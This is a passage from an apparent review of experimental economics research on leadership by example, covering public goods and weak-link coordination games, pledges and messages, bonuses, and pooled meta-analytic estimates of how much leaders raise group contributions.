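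Jack and Recalde cite similar field evidence from an experiment by d'Adda in eight Colombian villages. People whom their neighbours elected as leaders during the experiment were more likely to contribute a lot and less influenced by what others gave. Total contributions rose when contributions were public. The experiment supports the Bolivian result but does not replicate it, because the Colombian leaders had only just been elected and played repeatedly.

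### Shared identity and gender

A leader's influence may depend on what she has in common with her followers as well as on her standing. Drouvelis and Nosenzo (2013), in *Group Identity and Leading-by-Example*, gave players group identities in a game with one leader and two followers. When all three shared an identity, average contributions were more than 30 per cent higher than when players were given no identities.

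The benefit disappeared when only one follower shared the leader's identity, and also when the two followers shared an identity that the leader did not. One possible reason is that followers care what other followers will do, as they did in Erfurt, and expect less from an outsider. Drouvelis and Nosenzo call shared identity an effective but fragile way to promote cooperation. The 30 per cent figure comes from this one experiment.

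Gender could work in a similar way. Kumru and Vesterlund cite a field experiment on charitable giving by Croson and Shang, which found that donors were influenced by earlier donations from people of their own sex. If this holds more widely, neither sex has a general advantage as leader, and some members of a mixed group will be less inclined to follow whoever goes first.

Comparing groups led by men with groups led by women is a poor way to test whether followers respond to a leader's gender. In some of the studies Kumru and Vesterlund review, men were more willing to take risks and to trust others, and women were more likely to reciprocate. Male leaders paired with female followers might therefore do well even if nobody cared about the leader's gender. This is one reason Kumru and Vesterlund created status in the laboratory instead of using gender as a sign of it. The comparison between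 Bolivian presidents and other residents has the same problem, because the two groups differed in education and wealth as well as gender. A cleaner test would be to show followers identical contributions and vary only whether they believe a man or a woman made them.

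## Leading by words and leading by deeds

Most of the leaders described so far could influence others only by contributing. Outside the laboratory, leaders also make pledges, recommend what others should do and appeal to people's loyalty, all of which costs them less than contributing their own money first. In Hermalin's theory, followers discount such talk. In some experiments, however, followers responded to words almost as strongly as to deeds, while in others they hardly responded to words at all.

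### Pledging or contributing first

In *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*, Dannenberg (2015) compared leaders who contributed first with leaders who made a non-binding pledge. After a pledge, all the players contributed simultaneously, so the leader could give less than she had promised. Participants in Magdeburg played ten rounds in groups of four, with 25 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.4.

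In the data that Eisenkopf and Kölpin later pooled, groups without a leader contributed 35 per cent of their tokens and groups whose leader contributed first, 52 per cent. Leaders gave 61 per cent and followers 49 per cent. At those averages, a leader earned 30.5 tokens a round, a follower 33.5 and a member of a group without a leader 30.2. Leaders therefore lost nothing by going first, but nearly all of the gain went to their followers. Each condition had only ten groups, and contributions varied so much between groups that the true increase could easily be half or double the observed 17 percentage points.

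Pledges raised contributions only slightly compared with having no leader. One reason may be that followers can't be sure the leader will keep her pledge. Suppose she pledges all 25 tokens and each follower then gives 12. If she keeps her word, the pot holds 61 tokens and she earns 24.4. If she gives nothing, it holds 36 and she earns 39.4. A selfish leader would therefore pledge everything and give nothing, and followers who can't tell her from an honest leader have reason to discount any pledge.

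A pledge may still influence followers as much as a contribution does, provided that leaders promise more than they would give and followers don't discount the promise too heavily. In Dannenberg's experiment, leaders who contributed first gave about 15 tokens. If followers thought that leaders give three-fifths of what they pledge, a pledge of 25 would lead them to expect the same 15 tokens.

*Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation in social dilemma* (Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues, 2011) compared a first mover's non-binding announcement with a binding commitment and found that both raised contributions by a similar amount. First movers announced more than they were willing to commit, and second movers tended to give more after an announcement than after a commitment. If average contributions were similar, leaders who only made announcements must have given less than leaders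 who had to commit, so announcements shifted some of the burden to followers. But second movers seemed more motivated to reach the best outcome for the group when the first mover had made a commitment.

In a second setting, Dannenberg let players choose whether to lead and how. Most either made a pledge or did not lead at all, and few led by example, even though leading by example again raised contributions significantly and pledges again did little.

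People who chose to lead by example were particularly cooperative. But people also gave more when they were required to lead by example, so making an ordinary member lead can help too. In Rivas and Sutter's experiment, however, imposed leaders did not raise their groups' contributions.

### What the leader can say

A leader may be more persuasive if she can explain herself. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let one group member send a free-form text message to the others, who could not reply. Contributions rose substantially and varied less, and the effect of a single message lasted. This was surprising because the accepted view was that communication helps only when players exchange promises. The message also raised contributions when players had no strategic reason to cooperate, so followers were not just trying to keep a profitable relationship going.

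With a pledge, the leader tells followers only what she intends to give. In a free-form message, she can also point out that everyone gains if all contribute, and suggest an amount that conditional cooperators can all aim for. This may be why messages achieved more here than pledges did in Magdeburg. It can't be the whole explanation, because announcements worked in the experiment by Pogrebna and colleagues, and those were also non-binding statements about the first mover's own contribution.

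In another series of laboratory experiments, participants heard motivational speeches before playing a repeated public goods game. Speeches with more charismatic elements raised contributions by up to 19 per cent, although the effect varied with the social context.

Eisenkopf's *Words and deeds* (2020) provides further evidence that words can have much of the effect of a leader's example. Groups of three in Konstanz played 20 rounds, with 100 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's figures show that groups without a leader contributed 30 per cent of their tokens, while groups whose leader contributed first gave 61 per cent. At those averages, leaders earned about 123 tokens a round and followers 134, both more than the 115 earned by members of groups without a leader. Bruttel and colleagues, who include Eisenkopf, count the experiment among several in which a simple recommendation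 could largely replace the leader's example. They name Dannenberg's experiment and one by Eichenseer as exceptions.

Sahin, Eckel and Komai (2015), in *An experimental study of leadership institutions in collective action games*, found no significant benefit from words or deeds. In their public goods game, groups of six played 20 rounds with 9 tokens each, and whoever scored highest on a trivia quiz became the leader. Some leaders contributed first. Others privately suggested an amount to each member, and then everyone contributed simultaneously.

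Groups without a leader gave 6.1 tokens on average, compared with 6.7 in groups whose leader set an example and 6.6 in groups whose leader made suggestions. Since members already gave 68 per cent of their tokens without a leader, there was little room for improvement. Sahin and colleagues attribute this high baseline to a high return on contributions, although Eisenkopf and Kölpin list the MPCR as only 0.2. Both kinds of leader did help in a weak-link game, where everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group.

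However, leaders who contributed first gave about 1.4 tokens more than their followers, a significant gap, while leaders who made suggestions gave only 0.2 more. Followers gave about the same amount in both cases. A leader who can choose therefore has a financial reason to make a suggestion instead of contributing first, which fits the choices Dannenberg's players made.

Followers may treat a leader's recommendation as a promise. Sahin and colleagues cite an experiment by Levy, Padgitt and colleagues (2011), in which a leader's suggestions raised contributions when the leader was a person but not when it was a computer. They think that a person who suggests an amount implicitly commits to contributing it, and that followers respond to this commitment. Alternatively, followers may have felt no obligation to a computer. Either way, the result suggests that a leader's recommendation does more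 than give players a number to coordinate on, since a computer can do that equally well.

Words can also weaken cooperation, as Wilson and Sell found in 1997 with non-binding messages in a public goods game. According to Bruttel and colleagues, Feltovich and Grossman found that communication had less effect in larger groups, in a game where the group had to reach a minimum total contribution.

### Why a deed makes advice more credible

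Outside the laboratory, followers may doubt whether a leader's advice is good as well as whether she will keep her word. A neighbour who recommends solar panels may be repeating a sales pitch, but if she has bought them for her own roof, she probably believes they are worth the money. Researchers who study cultural evolution call such acts credibility-enhancing displays and argue that they spread beliefs more effectively than words alone.

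Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*. They studied a programme in 58 American towns in which community organisers encouraged residents to install solar panels. Organisers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 63 per cent more households than those who had not.

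The organisers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may have been more enthusiastic or worked harder. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore also ran survey experiments, in which they described an organiser to participants and randomly varied whether that organiser had installed panels. The organiser with panels was again more persuasive, apparently because participants were more confident that this organiser believed in solar panels.

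An organiser's purchase can be convincing even if it is not a sacrifice, as long as she would not have bought the panels if she had thought they were a bad investment. But a large contribution is poor evidence of a leader's goodwill if a selfish leader would have made it too.

Bruttel and colleagues created that situation in an experiment with 144 participants in groups of four. Each member had 100 points, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. Members each wrote a statement about how they would act as leader, and then the group elected one. The leader contributed first, followed by the others. The leader then decided how much of the pot to keep, and the followers shared the rest equally.

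A leader who planned to keep the whole pot would earn the most by contributing all 100 points, because each point would return 1.6 to her. If she planned to split the pot equally, each point would return only 0.4. Her contribution therefore gave followers no good reason to expect a fair share. If anything, a selfish leader had more reason to contribute a lot.

A leader's written statement was more informative than her contribution. Leaders who had written more specifically about fairness gave their followers a larger share. When voting, members favoured candidates who wrote more explicitly about fairness and efficiency. But when they decided how much to contribute as followers, they responded to the leader's contribution and hardly at all to her statement. People may be so used to trusting deeds over words that they do so even when the deed costs a selfish leader nothing.

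A visible gesture can also influence people when it costs almost nothing. In a laboratory experiment on donations to the charity United Way, some participants could choose to wear a pin saying they supported it. People who happened to see a wearer donated 69 per cent more than people who saw someone without the pin, and a second experiment with more statistical power replicated the result. Some of the difference may be due to people giving less after seeing someone who had chosen not to wear the pin.

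### Leaders who break their word

Followers have some reason to believe a leader's promises, because many people are reluctant to break them, but a dishonest leader can exploit that trust. Bruttel and colleagues cite an experiment by Eisenkopf and Bächtiger in which false promises could lead to particularly unequal outcomes, because the people deceived contributed a lot and got little back. A leader who meets the same followers again has more to lose by lying, since they can compare her last pledge with what she gave and discount her next one.

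*Un-Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* examines how much a pledge's effect depends on who makes it. In an online experiment modelled on climate change, two participants played repeatedly with a third, and the game included a pledge stage. The experimenters varied whether the third player was trustworthy and whether the other two could see this. Only trustworthy players could increase cooperation by making pledges. The study suggests this may be why concern for reputation makes international climate agreements more effective only when countries with good reputations take part.

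In workplaces, a supervisor's advice may even backfire if her conduct contradicts it. Fisher College of Business' *Words Without Deeds Don't Count* describes a survey by Dineen, Lewicki and Tomlinson of more than 1,000 employees in 28 branches of two banks. Employees who received more guidance were more helpful to their co-workers if their supervisors acted as they spoke, but less helpful and more likely to gossip if their supervisors did not. The survey cannot show that hypocrisy was the cause, because supervisors in a troubled branch might both give more guidance and find it harder to keep their word.

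*How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, a meta-analysis, also links consistency to better results. The match between a leader's words and deeds had stronger effects on trust, job performance and helpful behaviour than the leader's moral integrity did. Followers may thus care more about whether they can rely on what a leader says than about how principled she is.

A mismatch does not always do serious damage, however. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (2018) argues that people react badly when they see a large gap between words and deeds and think the leader is claiming moral credit she has not earned. A leader who recommends giving 20 tokens but contributes only 12 might therefore be forgiven if she admits she is giving less than she should. She would probably lose more trust if she presented herself as a model for the others.

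## Leading when the lowest effort decides the outcome

In a weak-link game, everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group. Hirshleifer, who introduced the game in 1983, gave the example of a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along their own land. The sea floods the whole island if the weakest dike breaks, so anyone who builds higher than a careless neighbour wastes the extra work.

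The standard payoffs come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

0.20 × lowest effort − 0.10 × own effort + 0.60.

| Lowest effort among the others | Player chooses 1 | Player chooses 4 | Player chooses 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
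| 4 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

A player always does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. If they all choose 7, dropping to 1 lowers her own earnings from 1.30 to 0.70, so even a selfish player has no reason to free ride. Doubt about the others' choices can still keep her from choosing 7, because choosing 1 earns 0.70 for certain, while choosing 7 earns only 0.10 if even one other player chooses 1.

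In large groups, players' doubts about one another usually lead to low effort. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) reports that van Huyck and his colleagues ran seven sessions with 14 to 16 players each, and that by the tenth round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven. Pairs almost always ended up at the highest effort. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) also attributes these results to players' uncertainty about one another.

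### Why one visible high effort may not be enough

With two players, a leader can remove the doubt completely. If she chooses 7, the highest effort, the follower earns 0.60 plus 0.10 for each unit of his own effort, so he chooses 7 too. She can predict this, so backward induction leads both players to choose 7, whereas in the public goods game it rules out any giving by selfish players.

The same reasoning applies to a longer sequence of players in which each sees every earlier choice. Weber, Camerer and Knez ran an experiment with three players moving in turn, and Li ran another. In both, average effort eventually rose by about one step, although some groups still failed.

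If three followers choose simultaneously after seeing the leader, they still have to trust one another. Suppose each goes to 7 with probability *p* and otherwise stays at 1. The leader's 7 pays off only if all three follow, which happens with probability *p*³. She gains on average if

1.30*p*³ + 0.10(1 − *p*³) > 0.70,

or *p*³ > 0.5, so *p* must exceed 0.79. Each follower has only two other people to worry about and needs *p* to exceed 0.71.

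Without a leader, all four players would need the 0.79. By going first, the leader therefore reduces her followers' uncertainty but not her own, and she gains only if her example makes them more likely to choose 7. If she goes only from 1 to 2, she risks 0.10 to gain 0.10, so she needs to be just as confident, though she loses less if she is wrong.

More followers make leading riskier, unlike in a public goods game with an unchanged MPCR. With nine, *p* must exceed 0.93.

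### Assigned and volunteer leaders

*Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) tested leadership with 108 participants at the University of Kent. In six sessions, people played in groups of four with no leader, with a leader chosen by lot, and with whoever chose first as the leader. They played ten rounds under each arrangement and changed groups between arrangements. In a seventh session, people played in groups of three without a leader. After each round, players learned only the lowest effort in their group, so they couldn't see whether others had tried to raise it.

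A player in a group of three is unsure what two others will choose, just like a follower in a group of four who has seen the leader's choice. If leaders only reduced uncertainty, their followers should choose about the same effort as players in groups of three.

The table shows averages over the ten rounds, except in the last column. The lowest efforts are calculated from players' earnings and the payoff formula.

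| | Leader's effort, or everyone's if there was no leader | Lowest effort | Earnings per player | Earnings in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Four players, assigned leader | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Three players, no leader | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Players in groups of four without a leader earned slightly less than the 0.70 they would have earned if everyone had always chosen 1. Groups with a leader earned significantly more, and their lowest effort rose over the rounds. By round 10 they had caught up with the groups of three but not overtaken them.

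Followers did respond to a good example. When the leader chose 7, they chose 5.5 on average, compared with 4.2 in groups of three. The gap already existed in the first round (5.2 compared with 4.3), before leaders could react to their group's behavior. So a leader's high effort seems to make followers more optimistic about one another, as in Erfurt.

Cartwright and colleagues call the benefit limited because most groups remained inefficient, which they attribute more to the leaders than to the followers. Leaders chose 7 only about a third of the time and chose 1 about a quarter of the time. They had some reason for caution, since leaders who chose 7 earned 0.73 on average, barely more than the 0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. Assigned leaders who chose 7 averaged 0.64 and volunteers averaged 0.82. These averages leave out what a high effort might earn in later rounds. But leaders may also have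 chosen 7 more often in groups that were already doing well, so the averages may overstate what it would have earned in a struggling group.

In the University of Kent's *Workplace leaders need to set good example to inspire others* (2013), Cartwright explains that a hard-working leader whose team lets her down loses twice, and he recommends rewarding leaders for their own performance. In this game, paying the leader 0.10 for each unit of her effort would remove her risk, and she would do best by always choosing 7, though her followers would still have to trust one another.

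Volunteers did not do significantly better than assigned leaders, although in some public goods experiments they gave much more. One reason may be that volunteering here reveals little about what a player intends to choose. A player who intends to choose 1 earns 0.70 whether or not he goes first, and 57 of the 240 volunteer choices were 1. A player who believes in leading by example may still prefer to let someone else take the risk.

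Leaders were most useful in groups whose lowest effort had already fallen to 1, the bottom of the scale. This happened in 37 groups with a leader. In 12 of them, the lowest effort later rose to 5 or more, each time because a leader chose 6 or 7. No group without a leader recovered that far.

A leader can apparently succeed in a larger group too. Cartwright and colleagues describe work by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch on groups of ten, in which the member with the highest test score led throughout. Efficiency improved immediately. The improvement lasted if everyone could see the lowest effort from earlier rounds, but efficiency declined if they could not.

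### Bonuses for groups stuck at low effort

Brandts and Cooper studied how groups recover from low effort when nobody has the official role of leader. Their participants, in Cleveland and Barcelona, played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four as employees of a firm. Each chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten, and earned

200 − 5 × own effort + bonus × lowest effort.

The table shows what an employee risks by raising her effort from 0 to 10 when everyone has been at 0, and how sure she must be that each of the other three will do the same.

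| Bonus | Gain if all follow | Loss if anyone does not | How sure she must be of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 94% |
| 8 | 30 | 50 | 85% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 79% |
| 14 | 90 | 50 | 71% |

The experimenters set the bonus at 6 for the first ten rounds to get groups stuck at low effort, and by round 10 the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 groups. They then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most groups. Of the 38 stuck groups whose bonus rose, 15 had all four members working 40 hours by round 20, while 11 still had someone working zero. The lowest effort did not improve in the groups that stayed at 6, so the pause to announce the bonus cannot explain the recoveries.

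A larger bonus did not help more. Of the 24 stuck groups given a bonus of 14, 7 reached full effort, compared with 8 of the 14 given the smaller increases. The published version, *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006), also reports that large increases had no more impact than small ones. Employees seem to have treated the announcement mainly as a signal for everyone to try again at the same time.

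Employees could see all four efforts after each round, so those who raised theirs first could lead by example. Every stuck group that got an increase had at least one member who immediately raised her effort by 20 hours or more. Groups with more such members tended to do better later, though the relationship was not quite statistically significant. In some groups the more cautious members followed, but in others their low effort led the leaders to cut back. When the increase came ten rounds later, as many people raised their effort at first, but they gave up sooner.

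Persistence also mattered when Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus from 14 back to 6 in ten groups. Eight of these had a lowest effort above zero before the cut. Two of the eight stayed at 40 hours throughout, and in the other six somebody reduced their effort at once. Two of those six recovered because the other members did not reduce theirs. In the remaining four, at least one other member followed the reduction, and the group settled at a lower level. With so few groups this is only suggestive, but it shows how a temporary bonus can have a lasting effect if enough members keep their effort up after it is cut.

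### Managers who can only talk

In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005), a fifth participant became the manager after round 10. The manager set the bonus and earned more when the lowest effort was higher, but did none of the work. Employees now saw only the lowest effort, so they could not lead one another by example.

| | No messages | Manager can write to employees | Both can write |
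|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort, all groups | 4.2 | 12.7 | 20.1 |
| Cleveland | 5.1 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
| Barcelona | 3.5 | 4.9 | 16.9 |

Average bonuses were similar in the three conditions, so higher pay cannot explain these differences. Part of the increase from 4.2 to 12.7 comes from where the sessions took place, because most groups without messages were in Barcelona and most with one-way messages were in Cleveland. In Barcelona, one-way messages made little difference, though only seven groups there had them.

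The most effective managers asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain, and implied that the employees were well paid. Asking for effort increased a manager's profit in that round by an estimated 33 per cent, while raising the bonus by one point slightly reduced it. When employees could write back, their most useful messages advised the manager how to approach the others. In a follow-up, *Are experienced managers experts at overcoming coordination failure?*, Cooper (2006) found that managers from an executive MBA programme used the effective strategy more often than undergraduates did.

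Words are easier to believe in this game than in a public goods game. With the standard payoffs, a player who promises an effort of 7 and is believed earns 1.30 by keeping her word and 0.70 by choosing 1. But followers must also believe that everyone else was convinced, which gets harder as the group grows. Cartwright and colleagues cite an experiment in which one player read out a prepared appeal for high effort. The appeal worked in pairs but not in groups of ten.

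### Which members lead the recovery

In *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*, Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006) expected members with lower effort costs to go first. They ran a similar experiment with 80 groups of four in Valencia. An hour of effort cost 7 on average in every group, but they distributed the costs among members in four ways. The bonus rose from 8 to 14 after ten rounds.

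With the higher bonus, a member whose effort costs 1 an hour needs to be only 42 per cent sure that each of the others will choose 10 hours for it to be worth raising her own effort from 0 to 10. She needs to be 86 per cent sure at a cost of 9, and nearly 98 per cent sure at a cost of 13.

Yet low-cost members were slightly less likely to lead. Brandts and colleagues defined strong leaders as those who raised their effort by at least 20 hours as soon as the bonus went up. Half of the low-cost members were strong leaders, compared with 60 per cent of the high-cost ones. The number of people who shared a member's cost predicted leadership better. Among members with a cost of 5, 43 per cent were strong leaders when one other member had the same cost and 55 per cent when two did. With a cost of 9, the figures were 57 and 68 per cent. People may find it easier to predict the behaviour of others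 in the same position, or may feel more loyalty to them.

One strong leader achieved little alone. In round 20, the lowest effort in a group averaged 4.0 with no strong leaders, 8.0 with one, 10.9 with two, 24.1 with three and 27.0 with four. Some groups with more strong leaders may simply have had more cooperative members, but the jump at three fits a game in which one doubter who chooses low effort can undo everyone else's.

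After the first move, cost did matter, mainly because high-cost members were less willing to follow. This helps explain why groups with three high-cost members and one low-cost member initially did somewhat better than groups with three low-cost members and one high-cost member. With the higher bonus, the lowest effort over the first ten rounds averaged 18.6 when three members had a cost of 9 and one had a cost of 1, compared with 12.7 when three had a cost of 5 and one had a cost of 13. In the first kind of group, the high-cost majority tended to start and the low-cost member followed readily, whereas in the second, the low-cost majority started but the high-cost member often held the group back. The differences between the four cost arrangements were weak and largely disappeared in the last ten rounds.

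### Doubt instead of temptation

Brandts and colleagues point out that a public goods game also becomes a kind of coordination game if most players are conditional cooperators, since each is willing to give if the others will. But a player who gives a little less than the others lowers their own earnings only in the weak-link game, so a group that reaches high effort there has less reason to reduce it. This may be why leaders' influence faded in Erfurt but grew over the rounds in Kent.

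A leader whom only some followers match, however, does much worse in the weak-link game than in the public goods game. Suppose two of three followers match her and the third does nothing. In the public goods game with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, she earns 24 tokens, 4 more than if nobody had contributed. In the weak-link game she earns 0.10 instead of 0.70.

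## What the experiments show when pooled

Leaders seemed to raise contributions in Magdeburg, but not in Erfurt or Aachen. With only 10 or 12 groups in each condition, chance could explain some of the difference in results. Two meta-analyses combine the experiments to get a more precise estimate.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin obtained the individual decisions from 14 experiments and converted every contribution into a share of the endowment. Eleven of these experiments included a simultaneous game, so they could compare 190 groups with a leader to 179 without one. Eichenseer combined the effects found in separate experiments. An early version of his analysis, in *Leadership in Social Dilemmas* (Eichenseer, 2019), covers nine experiments. Seven of them are also among Eisenkopf and Kölpin's eleven, so the two analyses rest largely on the same evidence.

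### The average and the spread

Groups with a leader contributed 51 per cent of their tokens on average, compared with 38 per cent for groups without one. After allowing for differences in design, Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate the gain at 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Eichenseer also finds that leaders help. His early estimate is 0.377 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the effect could be small or large.

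The table shows how widely the results vary. Besides experiments described earlier, it includes two from Hamburg, one by Eisenkopf and Walter and one by Eisenkopf and Kölpin with groups of three and six. *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* (Yu and Kocher, 2020) reports the Munich experiment with unequal returns. All contributions are percentages of the endowment.

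| Experiment | Group size | Average without a leader | Leader gives | Average with a leader | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moxnes and van der Heijden | 5 | 13.7 | 84.7 | 36.6 | +22.9 |
| Eisenkopf and Walter | 3 | 24.0 | 52.6 | 50.2 | +26.2 |
| Eisenkopf (Konstanz) | 3 | 30.1 | 67.3 | 60.7 | +30.6 |
| Dannenberg | 4 | 34.9 | 61.0 | 51.9 | +17.0 |
| Yu and Kocher | 4 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 43.3 | +7.3 |
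| Eisenkopf and Kölpin, small groups | 3 | 38.4 | 54.7 | 52.4 | +14.0 |
| Güth and colleagues | 4 | 40.2 | 61.1 | 52.4 | +12.2 |
| Rivas and Sutter, imposed leaders | 4 | 40.2 | 47.3 | 35.0 | −5.2 |
| Gächter and Renner | 4 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 48.2 | −3.0 |
| Gürerk and colleagues | 4 | 56.3 | 56.0 | 48.8 | −7.5 |
| Sahin and colleagues | 6 | 68.2 | 85.5 | 73.1 | +4.9 |
| Eisenkopf and Kölpin, large groups | 6 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 72.7 | −4.6 |

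The size of the average gain depends a good deal on the three experiments that Eisenkopf ran, alone or with a co-author. They account for 44 per cent of the groups and two of the largest gains. In the other eight experiments, groups with a leader gave about 7 points more than groups without one. Eisenkopf's experiments ran for 20 rounds, mostly with groups of three, and leaders may do better under those conditions.

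In the experiments where leaders did not raise contributions, they gave little more than people gave without a leader. If followers give 80 per cent of what the leader gives, a group of four averages 85 per cent of the leader's contribution. The leader must therefore give about 18 per cent more than members would give without a leader to keep the group's contributions from falling. Leaders in Aachen gave no more than members of groups without a leader, and those in Erfurt gave only 6 per cent more. The imposed leaders in Rivas and Sutter's experiment did give 18 per cent more, but their followers gave only about two-thirds of what the leaders gave. Across the pooled data, leaders gave 57 per cent more than people without a leader.

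Leaders raised contributions in all six comparisons where groups without a leader gave less than 40 per cent. Where groups already gave more than that, the results were mixed. Leaders have less room to raise contributions in generous groups, but chance could produce the same pattern, since any leader will look ineffective next to a control group that happens to be unusually generous. Chance variation in the control groups cannot be the whole explanation, because Güth and colleagues and Rivas and Sutter used the same 14 control groups and got opposite results. Eisenkopf and Kölpin appear to have counted those 14 groups twice. Counting them once hardly changes the averages but reduces the number of groups from 369 to 355.

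Some experiments outside this comparison also found no gain. Haigner and Wakolbinger found no significant effect of imposed leaders, and Potters and colleagues found none when followers knew the return on a contribution. Eichenseer also describes an experiment in India by Keuschnigg and Schikora, in which a leader lowered contributions in groups that mixed Hindus and Muslims. Keuschnigg and Schikora attribute this to poor examples by leaders and too little conditional cooperation among followers.

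### What a leader earns

On average across the pooled experiments, leaders gave 60 per cent of their tokens and followers 48 per cent. At those rates, with four players, an MPCR of 0.4 and 20 tokens each, a leader would earn 24.3 tokens, a follower 26.7 and a member of a group without a leader 24.5. The group gains from having a leader, but the followers get all of the gain. Eichenseer likewise finds that leaders earn less than followers but are usually no worse off than players in a simultaneous game.

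His ratio of followers' to leaders' contributions, 79 per cent, is close to the 80 per cent in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's averages. In their regression, however, followers give only about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader. The ratio is higher because it also includes what followers give even when the leader gives nothing, an estimated 9 per cent of their endowment.

One version of the regression, with a slope of 0.68, implies the following for four players with 20 tokens each.

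| Leader gives | Each follower gives | Follower's share of the leader's contribution | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | – | 22.1 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 85% | 24.2 |
| 20 | 15.3 | 77% | 26.4 |

A slope of 0.68 is above the break-even response of 0.5, so each extra token a leader contributes earns her about 0.2 tokens net. This is compatible with leaders earning no more on average than people without a leader, because a leader who gives nothing lowers her followers' contributions far below the 38 per cent that people give when there is no leader. Giving about half her tokens only brings her earnings back to the level of the simultaneous game, and by this estimate she would have to give nearly everything to be clearly better off.

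But the slope may overstate how far followers respond. The groups stayed together, so leaders with generous followers had reason to give more, and the regression cannot separate this effect from followers responding to the leader. Asking followers in advance what they would give for each possible leader contribution is safer, and Eichenseer compares four sets of such answers. Cartwright and Lovett found that followers responded too little for the leader to profit by giving when the MPCR was 0.4. Leaders did profit when it was 0.8. Leaders lost by giving in the two-player experiment by Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, and almost exactly broke even in an experiment by Frackenpohl, Hillenbrand and Kube. In the standard game, then, the leader's profit from giving an extra token is probably smaller than 0.2 and may be zero.

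### Later rounds

The gap in contributions between groups with and without a leader grew over time, whereas it should have shrunk if leaders were losing their influence. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that contributions fell by about 1.2 percentage points a round without a leader and 0.7 points with one, so a gap of 8 points at the start grew to about 13 by the tenth round. Leaders contributed about 10 points more than their followers throughout.

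The evidence that the gap widens depends on Eisenkopf and Walter's experiment. Without it, the difference in the rate of decline is no longer significant, and the gap starts at 6 or 7 points. There is therefore good reason to think that the benefit of a leader lasts for 10 or 20 rounds, but not that it grows.

Leading by example may be less effective when the leader role rotates. Eichenseer reports this pattern, and Eisenkopf and Kölpin find that groups with changing leaders contributed at least 13 points less than groups with a fixed leader. But this evidence comes mostly from comparing different experiments. Güth and colleagues tested fixed and rotating leaders in the same experiment and found no significant difference.

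### Larger groups

The estimated benefit of a leader shrinks as groups get larger. It is about 17 percentage points in groups of three, 11 in groups of four and 6 in groups of five, and it disappears in groups of six.

That last figure rests on two experiments with a total of 42 groups of six. In both, members gave so much without a leader that a leader had little room to raise contributions. In the Hamburg experiment, the MPCR was 0.5 in both group sizes, so a contributed token was worth 1.5 tokens to a group of three and 3 to a group of six. This may be why contributions without a leader were 38 per cent in groups of three and 77 per cent in groups of six. The only groups of five played Moxnes and van der Heijden's pollution game, where the experimenters told the leaders to show restraint. Eisenkopf and Kölpin describe the evidence on group size as rather limited.

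Each follower also seems to respond less in a larger group. The estimates imply that a follower adds about 0.75 tokens per token from the leader in a group of three and 0.54 in a group of six. But with an MPCR of 0.5, the response a leader needs from each follower to break even falls faster, from 0.5 to 0.2. Leading could therefore be more profitable in a larger group despite the weaker response. This fits the finding that leaders gave more in larger groups.

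Eichenseer describes two other experiments with larger groups. Figuieres and colleagues found that groups of four contributed more when players took turns than when they contributed simultaneously, though the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. With eight players, the difference was not significant. Komai and Grossman found that followers copied the leader less often in groups of nine than in groups of three, but they had no groups without a leader for comparison.

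### Which experiments and people are missing

Eisenkopf and Kölpin included only experiments that chose leaders at random and kept groups together. Their results therefore exclude leaders who volunteered, but the pooled gain may include some strategic matching by followers because the groups were fixed. Twenty experiments met the criteria, but Eisenkopf and Kölpin could use data from only 14.

Journals may also be more willing to publish experiments in which leaders succeed. Eichenseer found no sign of this in his nine experiments, but he warns that standard tests could easily miss it with so few. A large bias is less likely because Eisenkopf and Kölpin asked researchers on a professional mailing list for unpublished work, and because several of the published papers report no gain. Of the two experiments whose data Eichenseer could not obtain, only one found a significant benefit.

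Ten of the 14 experiments took place in Germany, and the others in Italy, England, Norway and the United States. Most participants in experiments like these are students, but Eichenseer cites some evidence that senior decision-makers are no more selfish. In a bargaining game, American policy and business elites made higher offers than undergraduates and were more likely to reject low ones. That suggests they care about fairness, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a leader when their organisation's interests were at stake.

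The sums of money were also small. In an experiment by Eichenseer and Moser in Regensburg, 92 participants could reinvest what they earned in each round. Each started with 2 euros and could reach about 34 after seven rounds if everyone contributed everything in every round. Groups with a randomly chosen leader ended up richer than groups without one, and their members' earnings were more equal. Leading by example therefore seems to work when reinvestment makes early cooperation matter more.

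### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

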